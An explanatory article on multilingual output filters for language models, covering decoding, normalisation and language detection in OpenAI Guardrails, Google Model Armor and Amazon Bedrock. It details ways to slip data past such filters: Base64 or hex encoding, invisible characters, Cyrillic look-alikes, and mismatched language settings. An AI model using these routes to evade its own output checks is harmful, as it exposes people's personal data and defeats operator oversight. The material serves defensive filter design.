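# Decode-and-rescan pipelines for finding harmful content and personal data in model output across languages

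## What a decode-and-rescan pipeline does

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes answers to prompts. Companies that offer these models often add an output filter, a program that inspects each answer before delivery and can block it, mask parts of it or log it. Output filters commonly look for harmful content, such as hate speech, threats or instructions for a crime, and for personal data. Personal data, usually abbreviated PII for "personally identifiable information", is anything that identifies a person or describes an identifiable one, such as a name, an ID number or a diagnosis.

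Language models write in dozens of languages and can also write in computer encodings, but many of the detectors in output filters work best on plain English. A decode-and-rescan pipeline is an output filter that tries to convert a model's answer into forms its detectors can handle. It standardises characters, decodes encoded strings or translates the text, then runs the detectors again on the result. Existing products tend to implement only some of these steps.

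### Two targets

Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning, and often no single word makes it harmful, so a harm detector gives a label or a score to the whole answer. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) points out that an expression can be harmless, reclaimed or simply dialect in one community and offensive in another. Human judges also disagree, most of all about politics and religion, according to *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that language models, tested in 28 languages, also struggle to judge harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

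A detector marks personal data as exact spans of characters. In Haystack, a software framework from deepset, each finding consists of a type (such as "email address"), the character positions and a confidence score, and the text itself is unchanged. If a span ends two digits early, masking it leaves part of a phone number visible. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (Cory and Küpper, 2026) describes a program that looks for personal data in web traffic. The program first identifies which types are present and then finds where each value begins and ends, because doing both at once produces more errors. Context also matters, since many names are ordinary words too. OpenAI has released a small model, Privacy Filter, that uses the surrounding text to find and mask personal data.

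A rough English translation may keep enough meaning to judge whether the text is harmful, but it is a poor basis for masking personal data, because translation reorders words and sometimes respells names.

### Why a detector built for English misses the same content elsewhere

The simplest detectors are patterns. An email pattern matches a run of letters, an @ sign and a domain name, and it works as well in Spanish as in English because the addresses look alike. It fails when the characters change. Computers store each character as a number, and characters that look the same can have different numbers, as the Latin and Cyrillic "a" do. Encodings change the text more by reversibly rewriting it as other characters. Base64, a common encoding that uses letters and digits, removes the @ sign and everything else the pattern matches.

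Names have no fixed format, so programs that look for them rely on trained models and nearby clue words. According to the documentation for Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, its recognisers depend on language, either in their logic or through the context words that raise their confidence scores. For example, an English recogniser can use the word "email" beside a string as a clue, but not the Spanish word "correo".

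Most harm detectors are classifiers, models trained on labelled examples, and those examples were largely in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues make this criticism of guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Developers list up to 119 languages for newer guards, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the training data leans heavily on machine translations of English material. Many classifiers also split words into fragments before processing them, and Dan and colleagues describe this step as brittle when writers vary their spelling or mix scripts. Both are common in everyday writing, through transliteration (Urdu in Latin letters, for example) or code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one message.

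The language of a request can change a guard model's verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translated only the user's instruction and found that most small guards then judged some identical actions differently, while the strongest commercial models' verdicts barely changed. A guard model also cannot replace a decoder. In examples from *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026), one guard reported made-up contents for a Base64 string, and another treated the encoding itself as a violation.

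### Why the answer needs a check as well as the prompt

A harmless-looking prompt can produce an answer containing someone's home address, particularly when the model answers from documents retrieved by a search step. The prompt filter usually has not scanned those documents.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, measured the two checks separately in a system of this kind. They wrote 100 English documents, planted one piece of invented personal data in each, and requested it in English, Chinese, German, Arabic and Swahili. The system used a language model to check each request before answering, then used a set of patterns to search the answer for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers.

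With the answer filter alone, none of the 60 documents containing an email address, phone number or identifier leaked it in any of the five languages. The filter's patterns did not cover names and postal addresses, and of the 40 documents containing these, 35 leaked after English requests and 17 after Swahili ones. Adding the check on the request reduced the leaks to zero in English, Chinese and German, but three documents still leaked in Arabic and seven in Swahili. The judge blocked every English request but only 77% of the Swahili ones. Li and colleagues suspect that translation made the intent of some requests less clear, while the answering model, which had the document, could still respond.

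In this small pilot, one model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated the requests, judged them and wrote the answers. The pilot included no innocent requests, so it could not measure false alarms. The scoring counted only verbatim copies, so a name that the model respelled in Arabic script did not count as a leak. The result still gives a reason to use both checks, because the patterns caught email addresses whatever the language of the request, and the judge stopped many requests for names that no pattern could catch.

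*Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic AI platform, argues more generally that safety training improves a model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee it, so filters have to monitor inputs and outputs while the system runs. NVIDIA's *PII Detection*, a documentation page for its guardrail toolkit, adds retrieved documents as a third place to check.

### The steps in order

A full pipeline keeps the original, normalises its characters, decodes encoded strings, identifies the language, translates the text or picks a detector for its language, scans every version, maps the findings back to the original, and then blocks, masks or passes the answer. An invented Spanish sentence about a fictional person shows what each step contributes:

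> Lucía Ferrer viene el martes; su correo es bHVjaWEuZmVycmVyQGV4YW1wbGUuY29t.

In English, Lucía Ferrer is coming on Tuesday, and her email address follows in Base64.

The program first stores an unaltered copy of the model's output, because every later step can lose information. The user should receive the model's own text, masked or not, rather than a translation of a translation.

Normalisation replaces different ways of storing the same or similar characters with one standard form. The í in Lucía can be a single character, or a plain i followed by a separate accent mark. If the model produced the two-part version, the name takes up characters 1 to 13 of the original text and the Base64 string takes up characters 45 to 76. Normalisation merges the two parts, which shifts everything after them one position earlier. Lucía can then match an entry in a list of first names that uses the single-character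 í.

Next the program searches for stretches of text that could be an encoding. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a standard string has a length divisible by four. This one has 32 characters and decodes to the 24-character address lucia.ferrer@example.com. Ordinary words can also pass this test. For example, "data" is valid Base64 but decodes to junk. Cory and Küpper therefore decode a string only if it fits a conservative pattern and yields mostly printable text, and OpenAI leaves decoding off by default in its Guardrails toolkit. Encodings can also be nested, so *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) calls for decoding repeatedly and rescanning at every level until the text stops changing.

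Language identification, which automatically labels a text's language, works better after decoding, since Base64 made up two-fifths of the original sentence. Once the program has identified the text as Spanish, it can use a Spanish detector, or it can translate the text and run an English detector on the translation, which is called translate-then-classify. Dan and colleagues warn that translation systems can introduce toxic wording or obscure it. An operator can also combine the two approaches, as the example does by using a Spanish detector for names and an English classifier for harm.

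| Version | Email pattern | Spanish name detector | English harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no match | may miss "Lucía" because of the split accent | unreliable score on Spanish text |
| Normalised | no match | Lucía Ferrer, characters 1–12 | unreliable score |
| Normalised and decoded | address, characters 44–67 | Lucía Ferrer, characters 1–12 | unreliable score |
| English translation of the decoded text | address, characters 49–72 | wrong language for this detector | harmless |

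The pipeline scans every version of the text, not only the last, because no single row has all the findings. For example, if a translator rendered a surname as an ordinary word, any scan of the English text would miss the person's name.

To mask a finding in the original text, the program has to record where each decoded stretch came from. The pattern found the address at characters 44 to 67 of the decoded text. Those 24 characters came from 32 characters of the normalised sentence, which sit at 45 to 76 in the original. A translation has no such character-by-character correspondence, so a finding there needs a separate step that aligns the two texts, unless the verdict applies to the whole answer.

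The last step depends on the operator's policy. An operator who masks all personal data would deliver "XXXX viene el martes; su correo es XXXX." A clinic whose staff need to know who is coming on Tuesday would leave the name in. The operator must also decide whether the filter should deliver the answer unchecked (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed) when a step breaks, for example because the translation service does not respond.

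### Measuring a filter

Suppose testers give a harm filter 1,000 English answers, 50 of them harmful, and then 1,000 comparable answers in another language.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 20 of 950 | 1 of 950 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| Precision | 67% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| False-positive rate | 2.1% | 0.1% |
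| Accuracy | 97.0% | 95.9% |

Recall is the share of items containing harmful content or personal data that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that were correctly flagged, which is 40 out of 60 in English and 10 out of 11 in the other language. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it falls sharply when either is low. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags.

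Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hardly differs between the columns, even though the filter misses four-fifths of the harmful answers in the second. This happens in practice. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard model of that name, compares it with others, and reports that several reach high precision outside English by flagging too little, so their accuracy looks good while their recall drops sharply.

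AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful answer scores higher in three of the four pairs and the AUC is 0.75. AUC does not depend on the threshold above which a filter acts. If every score in Swahili were 0.3 lower than in English, the AUC within Swahili would stay the same, but a filter with a fixed threshold would miss far more harmful answers.

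For personal data, the same arithmetic applies to spans of text, but testers must also decide whether marking only "Lucía" in "Lucía Ferrer" counts as finding the name.

### How models themselves behave outside English

How much a filter has to catch depends on how often the model produces harmful content or personal data. The studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed usually found that models behave more safely in English than in other languages, but newer and much larger measurements complicate this finding.

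Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, put 315 requests, most of them harmful, to 61 model configurations in ten languages. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million responses. The configurations are far from independent, because they came from only 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each run at up to four randomness settings. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses. Two of the researchers checked 300 of its grades; one agreed with its safe or unsafe rating in 93% of cases and the other in 97%.

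A raw failure rate cannot separate a weak model from a hard request or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues therefore borrowed item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. Their model is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On the side of ability, θ is the configuration's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. On the side of difficulty, β is how hard the request is in English, γ how hard the language is overall, and τ whatever extra difficulty this particular request has in this particular language. The factor α expresses how sharply a request separates safe configurations from unsafe ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a safe response is one half. At the average α of 2.72, half a unit more ability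 raises it to about 80%.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as the older studies would predict. Across all Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. Failure to understand the request explains little of this gap, since correcting for it changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with more from GPT and fewer from Grok.

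English was also the least safe language in the pooled data, but this is largely due to Grok's large share of the sample. However, the τ values indicate that, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values.

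The study covers only closed models, mostly the smaller and cheaper versions from 2024 and 2025, and does not explain the reversal in English. Its results give anyone running a filter a reason not to assume that English answers need the least checking, since that depends on the model. Responses were also less consistent in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training. In these languages, the same configuration more often gave a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next, so a safe test result in Javanese is weak evidence that the next answer will be safe.

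## OpenAI Guardrails: decoding text and scanning it again for personal data

OpenAI Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for Python and TypeScript that developers wrap around their calls to a language model. Both versions include a check named "Contains PII" that looks for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar data. The check normalises the text, decodes encoded strings, scans the result and traces each finding back to the original. It doesn't identify the language or translate, so it covers only the part of a decode-and-rescan pipeline that deals with characters and encodings.

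According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, developers can run preflight checks before the request reaches the model, input checks alongside the model, and output checks on what the model has written. A check that finds a violation triggers what OpenAI calls a tripwire. By default, this raises an error in the application instead of returning an answer.

### One sentence with four email addresses

OpenAI's *Contains PII*, the documentation page for the TypeScript version, includes a sample result that lists one plain email address and three encoded ones. In a single sentence they look like this:

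> Contact user@email.com or am9obkBleGFtcGxlLmNvbQ== or 6a6f686e406578616d706c652e636f6d or %6a%6f%65%40domain.com

The string that starts with "am9o" is john@example.com in Base64. The one that starts with "6a6f" is the same address in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two characters from 0–9 and a–f. The last string is joe@domain.com, partly in URL encoding, which replaces a character with a percent sign and its hexadecimal value.

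The check first converts the text to NFKC, one of the standard forms for Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character. This turns a full-width ＠, common in East Asian typing, into the ordinary @ that an email pattern matches. The check then removes zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but can stop a pattern from matching an address that contains them. Neither step changes text written entirely in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, so the example and other ASCII-encoded strings reach the decoder intact.

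A scan of the normalised text finds user@email.com. It can also find an address that directly follows an equals sign in a web request. If the developer has left decoding off, the check ends here and misses the other three addresses.

With decoding on, the program looks for hexadecimal before Base64, because every hexadecimal digit is also a legal Base64 character. The hexadecimal string above has 32 characters, a multiple of four, so it could also be read as Base64. Decoding it as Base64 gives 24 bytes that are not valid text, and the program would miss john@example.com. The program is very unlikely to mistake Base64 for hexadecimal, because only 22 of the 64 Base64 characters can occur in hexadecimal. A random 24-character Base64 string would look like hexadecimal less than once in a hundred billion tries.

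URL encoding needs different treatment because it often changes only some of the characters. In the example, it encodes "joe@" and leaves "domain.com" unchanged. Decoding only the encoded part would produce "joe@", which is not an email address, so Guardrails URL-decodes the whole text to recover the full address.

The second scan then runs on this decoded text and finds all four addresses, but not where they stood in the original:

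| Address | Characters in the original | Characters in the decoded text |
|---|---|---|
| user@email.com, plain | 9–22 | 9–22 |
| john@example.com, from Base64 | 27–50 | 27–42 |
| john@example.com, from hexadecimal | 55–86 | 47–62 |
| joe@domain.com, from URL encoding | 91–112 | 67–80 |

Every decoded string is shorter than its encoded form, so positions in the decoded text no longer match those in the original. By the start of the last address, they differ by 24 characters. A program that masked characters 67–80 of the original would cover part of the hexadecimal string and leave joe@domain.com untouched. Guardrails maps each finding back to the encoded string it came from and reports that string. It masks a plain address as EMAIL_ADDRESS and an encoded one as EMAIL_ADDRESS_ENCODED, so a reader of the logs can tell them apart. OpenAI's sample is a little inconsistent, since it lists three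 encoded strings but its masked sentence has only two encoded placeholders.

The documentation describes a single round of decoding, so an address encoded twice in Base64 would probably still be encoded afterwards. OpenAI's pages for the check give no recall or false-positive rate for the decoding step, so its accuracy on real answers is unknown.

### What the code reviewers argued over

One issue in the November 2025 code review of the decoding step was whether it should run only when a developer asks for it. OpenAI made it optional and off by default. A reasonable argument for this is that programming assistants write many long identifiers that look like encodings, and decoding them takes time and risks false alarms. But a developer who accepts the defaults gets no protection against encoded data, and may not realise it. OpenAI's sample program, in a code change titled *Update PII to handle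 encoded content*, turns decoding on for both the user's messages and the model's answers.

Another issue was how long a string must be before the program tries to decode it. A US social security number such as 123-45-6789 has 11 characters, which become 16 in Base64 and 22 in hexadecimal. The address user@email.com becomes 20 in Base64. With a minimum of 20 characters, a filter would find the address but miss the social security number in Base64. Lowering the minimum to 16 would catch both, but the program would also try to decode ordinary words such as "Responsibilities", which has 16 letters and is valid Base64.

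That word does little harm, because it decodes to bytes that are not valid text, which a program can discard. Numbers can cause more trouble. The digits 4111111111111111, a card number that payment companies use for testing, are also 16 legal hexadecimal characters. They decode to the letter A followed by seven control characters, which is valid text, though meaningless. A decoder with a low minimum length could replace the card number with this text. The second scan would then miss the card number, though the scan of the undecoded text would still catch it.

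The reviewers also had to decide how to handle very large decoded strings. Scanning the whole string could use too much memory, but scanning only the beginning would miss an address after the cut-off. The check instead raises an error when the decoded content exceeds a size limit, so on its own it fails closed.

The toolkit around it, however, fails open by default. In the source code that OpenAI's *Runtime* reproduces, an error inside a check returns a result with the tripwire off and a flag marking the failed execution, and the application continues. The oversized string would reach the user unless the developer had set raise_guardrail_errors to true or written code to check the flag. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls the default "fail-safe" and the stricter setting "fail-secure", which could easily mislead a developer who takes "safe" to mean that the output is blocked. The TypeScript version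 has the same default, according to OpenAI.

The rule for the size limit also applies if a check has an invalid setting or its model is unavailable, so an operator who relies on Guardrails to keep personal data out of answers needs the strict option.

### Why the check can block an answer but not mask it

The check has two modes. In masking mode, the default, it replaces each finding with a placeholder and lets the text continue. In blocking mode, a finding triggers the tripwire. OpenAI supports masking only for the user's message before it reaches the model. In its documentation, OpenAI tells developers to use blocking for the model's answers and warns that masking "will not work as expected".

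The code suggests why. The function that runs the checks passes a text to each one and collects the results. The masked text is a field in one of those results, and the function never writes it back into the answer. At the preflight stage, the toolkit can put the masked text into the request before sending it. But after the model has answered, the application reads the answer from the model's response, which still contains the original text.

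A developer can easily get this setting wrong. The first sample configuration in OpenAI's *Quickstart* uses "Contains PII" to check the model's output for email addresses and phone numbers, but doesn't turn blocking on. Blocking is off by default, so the check would run in the mode that OpenAI says does not work on output. It could report a phone number in its results, but the user would still receive the number. The later sample program, which turns decoding on, correctly uses masking for the user's messages and blocking for the model's answers.

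Blocking also withholds the whole answer, even if it is long and useful and contains only one phone number. Since the check can't mask answers, the mapping of positions is mostly useful for the user's own messages. For answers, the operator can only use it to see which string caused the block.

### How a name pattern matched ordinary Spanish

The TypeScript version uses only patterns to find personal data, even names. Its PERSON pattern matched any two capitalised words, so it counted "New York", "The User" and "European Union" as people, according to OpenAI.

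A second pattern, labelled NRP, was broader and matched any two consecutive words. OpenAI's examples are "the user" and the Spanish phrases "crea un" (create a) and "nuevo cliente" (new customer). Together the Spanish phrases make a normal request, which the check could turn into two placeholders in masking mode, leaving the model with nothing to act on. In blocking mode it could stop almost any answer longer than one word.

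There seems to have been confusion about what NRP was meant to find. On OpenAI's TypeScript page, it means national registration numbers, and the page recommends using number patterns for Singapore, the UK, Finland and South Korea instead of NRP. In Microsoft's Presidio, the letters stand for a person's nationality, religious group or political group. Mend's *PII*, a software-security company's documentation for a very similar check, uses the same meaning as Presidio. Someone who follows OpenAI's advice will find identity numbers but not a statement that a named person is a Catholic or a socialist.

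OpenAI removed both patterns from the defaults in version 0.2.0 because of false positives, which it said were a particular problem in languages other than English, such as Spanish and French. It did not explain why. The pattern that matches any two words is no better in English, but the name pattern's accuracy depends more clearly on the language. German capitalises every noun, so harmless pairs of capitalised words are common. Arabic, Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, so the pattern cannot find names written in their scripts.

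Since the change, the TypeScript check no longer looks for names or NRP by default. This removes the false alarms but reduces recall for names to zero. Developers can turn the old patterns back on, which logs a warning, or follow OpenAI's advice and use a trained model for names.

### The Python version reads every answer as English

The Python version, documented on a separate page also titled OpenAI's *Contains PII*, uses Presidio, so it can look for names with a trained model. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, Presidio combines such models with patterns, which may include an extra check that a match is valid, and the caller must specify the language of the text in every call to the analyser.

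By default, Microsoft supplies Presidio with recognisers and models only for English. OpenAI's *Make Presidio a required dependency*, a change to the Python code, creates a single analyser and reuses it. The analyser runs a deliberately small model from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. The check's settings let a developer choose which types of data to look for, whether to block or mask them, and whether to decode text, but not which language to use. The check therefore appears to load only English, whatever language the model has answered in.

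The email pattern still works on a Spanish answer, but the English model can miss names. *Multi-language data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio*, an older guide from LangChain, a company that makes tools for language-model applications, ran Presidio with a large English model on "Me llamo Sofía" (my name is Sofía), and Presidio left the name in. This single example can't establish a failure rate. The guide also warns that an English model may mistake foreign words for names. Recognisers for other languages, such as one for Spanish tax numbers, don't run when the call specifies English.

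Microsoft's *Customizing NLP models* adds Spanish to Presidio with a short configuration that loads a Spanish spaCy model beside the English one. To do the same in Guardrails, a developer would have to change the check's code. The developer would also need to know the language of each answer to choose between the models, and Guardrails has no step for detecting it. Decoding makes this gap more noticeable, because the program might correctly recover a Spanish sentence from Base64 and then scan it for names with an English model.

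### What NFKC brings together

Normalisation is the only step in Guardrails that deals with writing systems other than the Latin alphabet, and it does less than its name suggests. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonical equivalents should always look and behave the same, like the two ways of storing the í in Lucía. Compatibility equivalents represent the same underlying character but can look different, like a full-width A and an ordinary A, or the joined "ﬁ" of book printing and the separate letters f and i.

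NFKC merges both canonical and compatibility equivalents, while the milder form NFC merges only canonical ones. NFKC splits each character into its components until nothing can be split further, and puts any accents into a fixed order. It then recombines letters and accents where a single character exists for the pair.

NFKC makes filtering easier. Japanese text can contain katakana, a script often used for foreign names, in half-width or full-width form. NFKC converts both to the same characters, so a filter's list needs only one spelling of each name. It also converts full-width Latin letters and digits to ordinary ones, so an email or phone pattern can match them.

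The same process can also destroy meaning. It turns superscripts into normal digits, so 10⁹ (a billion) becomes 109. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to lowercasing text, which helps with matching but isn't always appropriate for the text itself.

NFKC can also make a text longer. For example, it expands the single square Japanese character for "apartment" into four characters, which moves every later position by three.

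Normalising text once at the start isn't always enough. A Base64 string may decode to an email address with a full-width ＠, which normalisation couldn't convert while the string was encoded. The Unicode Consortium also notes that joining two normalised strings can produce text that isn't normalised, because an accent at the start of the second may combine with a letter at the end of the first. A decoder that puts decoded strings back into a sentence should therefore normalise the result again before scanning it.

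NFKC does not merge characters merely because they look alike or mean the same. It leaves the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" distinct, and it does not convert the Arabic-Indic digits, which many Arabic texts use in place of 0 to 9. In JavaScript, which TypeScript compiles to, the standard pattern for a digit matches only 0 to 9, so a pattern that relies on it would miss a phone number in Arabic-Indic digits. A program can easily fix this by using the numerical value Unicode records for each digit to produce a copy of the text with ordinary digits.

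### Invisible characters that carry meaning

Guardrails strips zero-width characters because someone can use them to hide an email address. If "example" contains an invisible character, a reader still sees john@example.com, but an email pattern may not match it.

Two of these characters also have legitimate uses. The zero-width non-joiner stops adjacent letters from connecting, and the zero-width joiner affects how letters combine. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of six Persian letters that mean "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without the non-joiner. In Sinhala, removing the joiner from the name of Sri Lanka changes the first word's appearance to a degree the Consortium calls unacceptable.

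A filter that delivered its cleaned copy would introduce spelling mistakes into Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala answers. Even if the filter uses the copy only for scanning, a Persian name detector would receive words that may be spelt differently in its training data.

A more selective filter could use the rules that the Consortium wrote for identifiers such as user names and domain names. Those rules allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and allow both joiners and non-joiners in certain letter combinations of Indic scripts. Latin letters don't connect this way, so the filter could remove an invisible character from "example" but keep a non-joiner in a Persian word. However, Tamil uses a joiner in only one case, and the rules allow it in many others where it makes no visible difference, so a joiner could still hide something in Tamil text.

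### Why folding look-alikes damages Russian

A program needs a table of easily confused characters to catch a Cyrillic "а" inside a Latin word. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* supplies one, along with a procedure for comparing two strings. The program converts each string to a "skeleton" by separating letters from their accents, removing invisible characters, replacing each remaining character with a standard look-alike, and separating the accents again. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match, as with "paypal" in Latin letters and "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic ones.

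Skeletons are for comparing strings, and the Consortium says they are not meant for display. They are also a poor input for patterns that detect personal data. In one of the Consortium's examples, the digit 1 becomes a lower-case L because the two look alike. The skeleton of 123-45-6789 would then begin with a letter, so a pattern for social security numbers would miss it.

The library translit uses a gentler version that replaces look-alike letters but leaves digits alone, since it is meant for text full of version numbers and quantities. Its filter setting correctly turns "pаypаl", written with a mix of Latin and Cyrillic letters, into "paypal". But it also turns Москва, the Russian name for Moscow, into "mocĸвa", because it replaces the Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones and leaves в, which has no close match. A Russian detector would probably not recognise the result as a place.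 The library's developers include this as an example of what not to do. They recommend transliteration, which gives "Moskva", when someone needs a searchable version in Latin letters.

An even cruder method deletes every non-ASCII character. According to translit's documentation, an option in deepset's Haystack works this way. It reduces "Привет мир" (hello world) to a single space. A filter that scanned only the stripped text would miss any personal data written in Cyrillic.

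One way to limit the damage is to replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* defines a test for such words, in which the program lists the scripts each character can occur in and checks whether all the characters share one. The characters in the fake "pаypаl" share none, while the letters of Москва are all Cyrillic, so the program would change only "pаypаl". The test also allows for Japanese, which normally combines several scripts. Ordinary code-switching should cause little trouble if each word keeps to one script.

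This still misses a word made entirely of look-alikes. The letters of "ѕсоре" are all Cyrillic, but it looks like the English "scope". A program can check whether a word has a look-alike in another script, but the Consortium warns that this will flag many legitimate words because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. The Consortium suggests that a browser might accept a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" under a Cyrillic domain ending and warn the user when it appears under ".com". An output filter could do the same for email addresses and links, but ordinary prose has no domain ending to check.

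### Scanning several copies

No single cleaned version suits every detector, because each conversion that reveals one kind of data can hide another:

| Copy of the text | What it helps to find | What it can hide or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | names in their own script and spelling | encoded data and unusual character forms stay hidden |
| NFKC without zero-width characters | full-width addresses, addresses split by invisible characters | Persian and Indic spellings, superscripts |
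| Ordinary digits | phone and ID numbers in Arabic-Indic digits | positions, if the program does not track them |
| Decoded | data in Base64, hexadecimal or URL encoding | plain numbers that pass for hexadecimal |
| Look-alikes replaced | Latin words with Cyrillic letters in them | real Russian words |

Guardrails already works this way on a small scale, scanning the normalised text first and then the decoded text. The decoded text can't simply replace the normalised text, because a card number can be mistaken for hexadecimal and lost in decoding.

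More scans also bring more false alarms. If each of four scans wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and their mistakes were independent, about 3.9% of harmless answers would trigger at least one. That is a lot of answers to lose if the filter can only block, so it makes sense to run each detector only on the copies that suit it. A Russian name detector should run on the original, an email pattern on the normalised and decoded copies, and a list of forbidden web domains on the copy with look-alike characters replaced.

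## Google Model Armor and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails: what two cloud filters cover

Model Armor and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are filtering services that Google and Amazon run in their own data centres. A developer sends them a prompt or an answer and gets back a verdict and, in some set-ups, a masked copy of the text. Model Armor can identify a text's language and translate from it, but it does not decode encoded text, unlike OpenAI Guardrails, which decodes text but ignores its language. Bedrock Guardrails relies on models that Amazon has tuned or tested in dozens of languages.

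Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists separate filters for harmful content, personal data, malicious links, child sexual abuse material and prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to take control of a model). The harm filter has four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. The developer sets the confidence level required to report a match in each category. Model Armor can either log a match or return a verdict to block, but the calling service must do the blocking.

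### How Model Armor reads other languages

Developers have to turn on Model Armor's multi-language detection, either for a single request or once in a template of settings. Model Armor then identifies the language of each text, unless the developer states it in the request. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* recommends stating the language "for more accurate results".

The 5 March 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) mentions an improved "translation process" for non-English requests, meant to make the service more available and efficient. Google Cloud's older page *feature availability by region* says that the filters for harm and prompt injection support only English where multi-language detection is unavailable. Together these suggest that Model Armor translates the text into English and classifies the translation, but Google doesn't confirm this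 or explain whether the filters also scan the original.

In June 2025 Google listed nine languages in which it had tested these two filters: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Google Cloud says the filters can work in other languages, but the results might vary in quality.

Location also affects coverage. Some customers need their text to stay in one country or region while a service processes it. Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* shows that when this is required, multi-language detection is unavailable in Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil. Google explains that some features depend on services that could process data elsewhere.

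A bank in Tokyo that must keep its customers' text in Japan therefore loses the setting it needs for Japanese, even though Japanese is one of the nine tested languages. In Seoul, the same rule leaves only the personal-data filter available. Since August 2026, developers have been able to lift the rule for data that Google is processing or transmitting, which restores the missing features. Lifting it may be illegal for some customers, who would need another filter.

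### When the stated language is wrong

Until 27 February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the language it detected differed from the one the developer had stated.

Suppose a Spanish travel company specifies "Spanish" as the language in every request to Model Armor, and a customer asks its chatbot to write a message in Swahili to a hotel in Mombasa. Model Armor would have detected Swahili instead of Spanish and left the answer unchecked. An application that blocked only the answers Model Armor flagged would then have delivered it. A user could have caused this deliberately by asking for an answer in another language, or it could have happened by accident if the detector mistook a short Spanish answer for Portuguese.

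Model Armor now relies on the stated language instead of trying to detect one, which solves the problem of the short Spanish answer. The Swahili message now reaches the filters, but labeled as Spanish. If Model Armor translates it from Spanish, the result will probably be a mixture of untranslated Swahili and nonsense, in which an English classifier finds nothing wrong. The application would then receive an ordinary "no match". Under the old rule, a careful developer could at least have looked for skipped requests, but this error gives no obvious sign that anything went wrong.

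Developers can easily state the wrong language or use the wrong code for it. The language in a user's account settings may not be the language of the conversation, and a user may ask in English for an answer in Swahili. Google Cloud's reference page for the setting, *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata*, specifies an ISO 639 language code, but Google's sample request uses "jp", the country code for Japan, instead of "ja", the language code for Japanese.

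Automatic detection is therefore usually the safer choice for answers, unless the application controls which language the model writes in. For extra caution, the application could run its own language identifier and, if the detected language differs from the expected one, have the filter check the answer once for each language.

### Short and mixed messages

Automatic language detection makes mistakes too. It relies on sequences of letters and words that are typical of each language, and a short message contains few of them. Some words also belong to more than one language, such as "die", which is an English verb and a German article, and "gift", which means "poison" in German. An answer containing only a name and a phone number isn't in any particular language.

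Messages that mix languages cause a different problem. "Nitakucall kesho", an informal Kenyan way to say "I'll call you tomorrow", has the English verb "call" inside a Swahili word. A language identifier that gives each message one label misses one of the two languages, so any harmful content or personal data in that language goes to the wrong detector. Identifying the language of each sentence helps when people switch languages between sentences, but not when they switch within one.

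An identifier can also recognise only the languages on its list. Protect AI, a security company, makes *Language Scanner* to check the language of prompts. The company says the scanner's model supports 22 languages, although the page names only 20. These include Swahili and Urdu but not Korean, so the model can only give a Korean message a wrong label or a low score for every language it supports.

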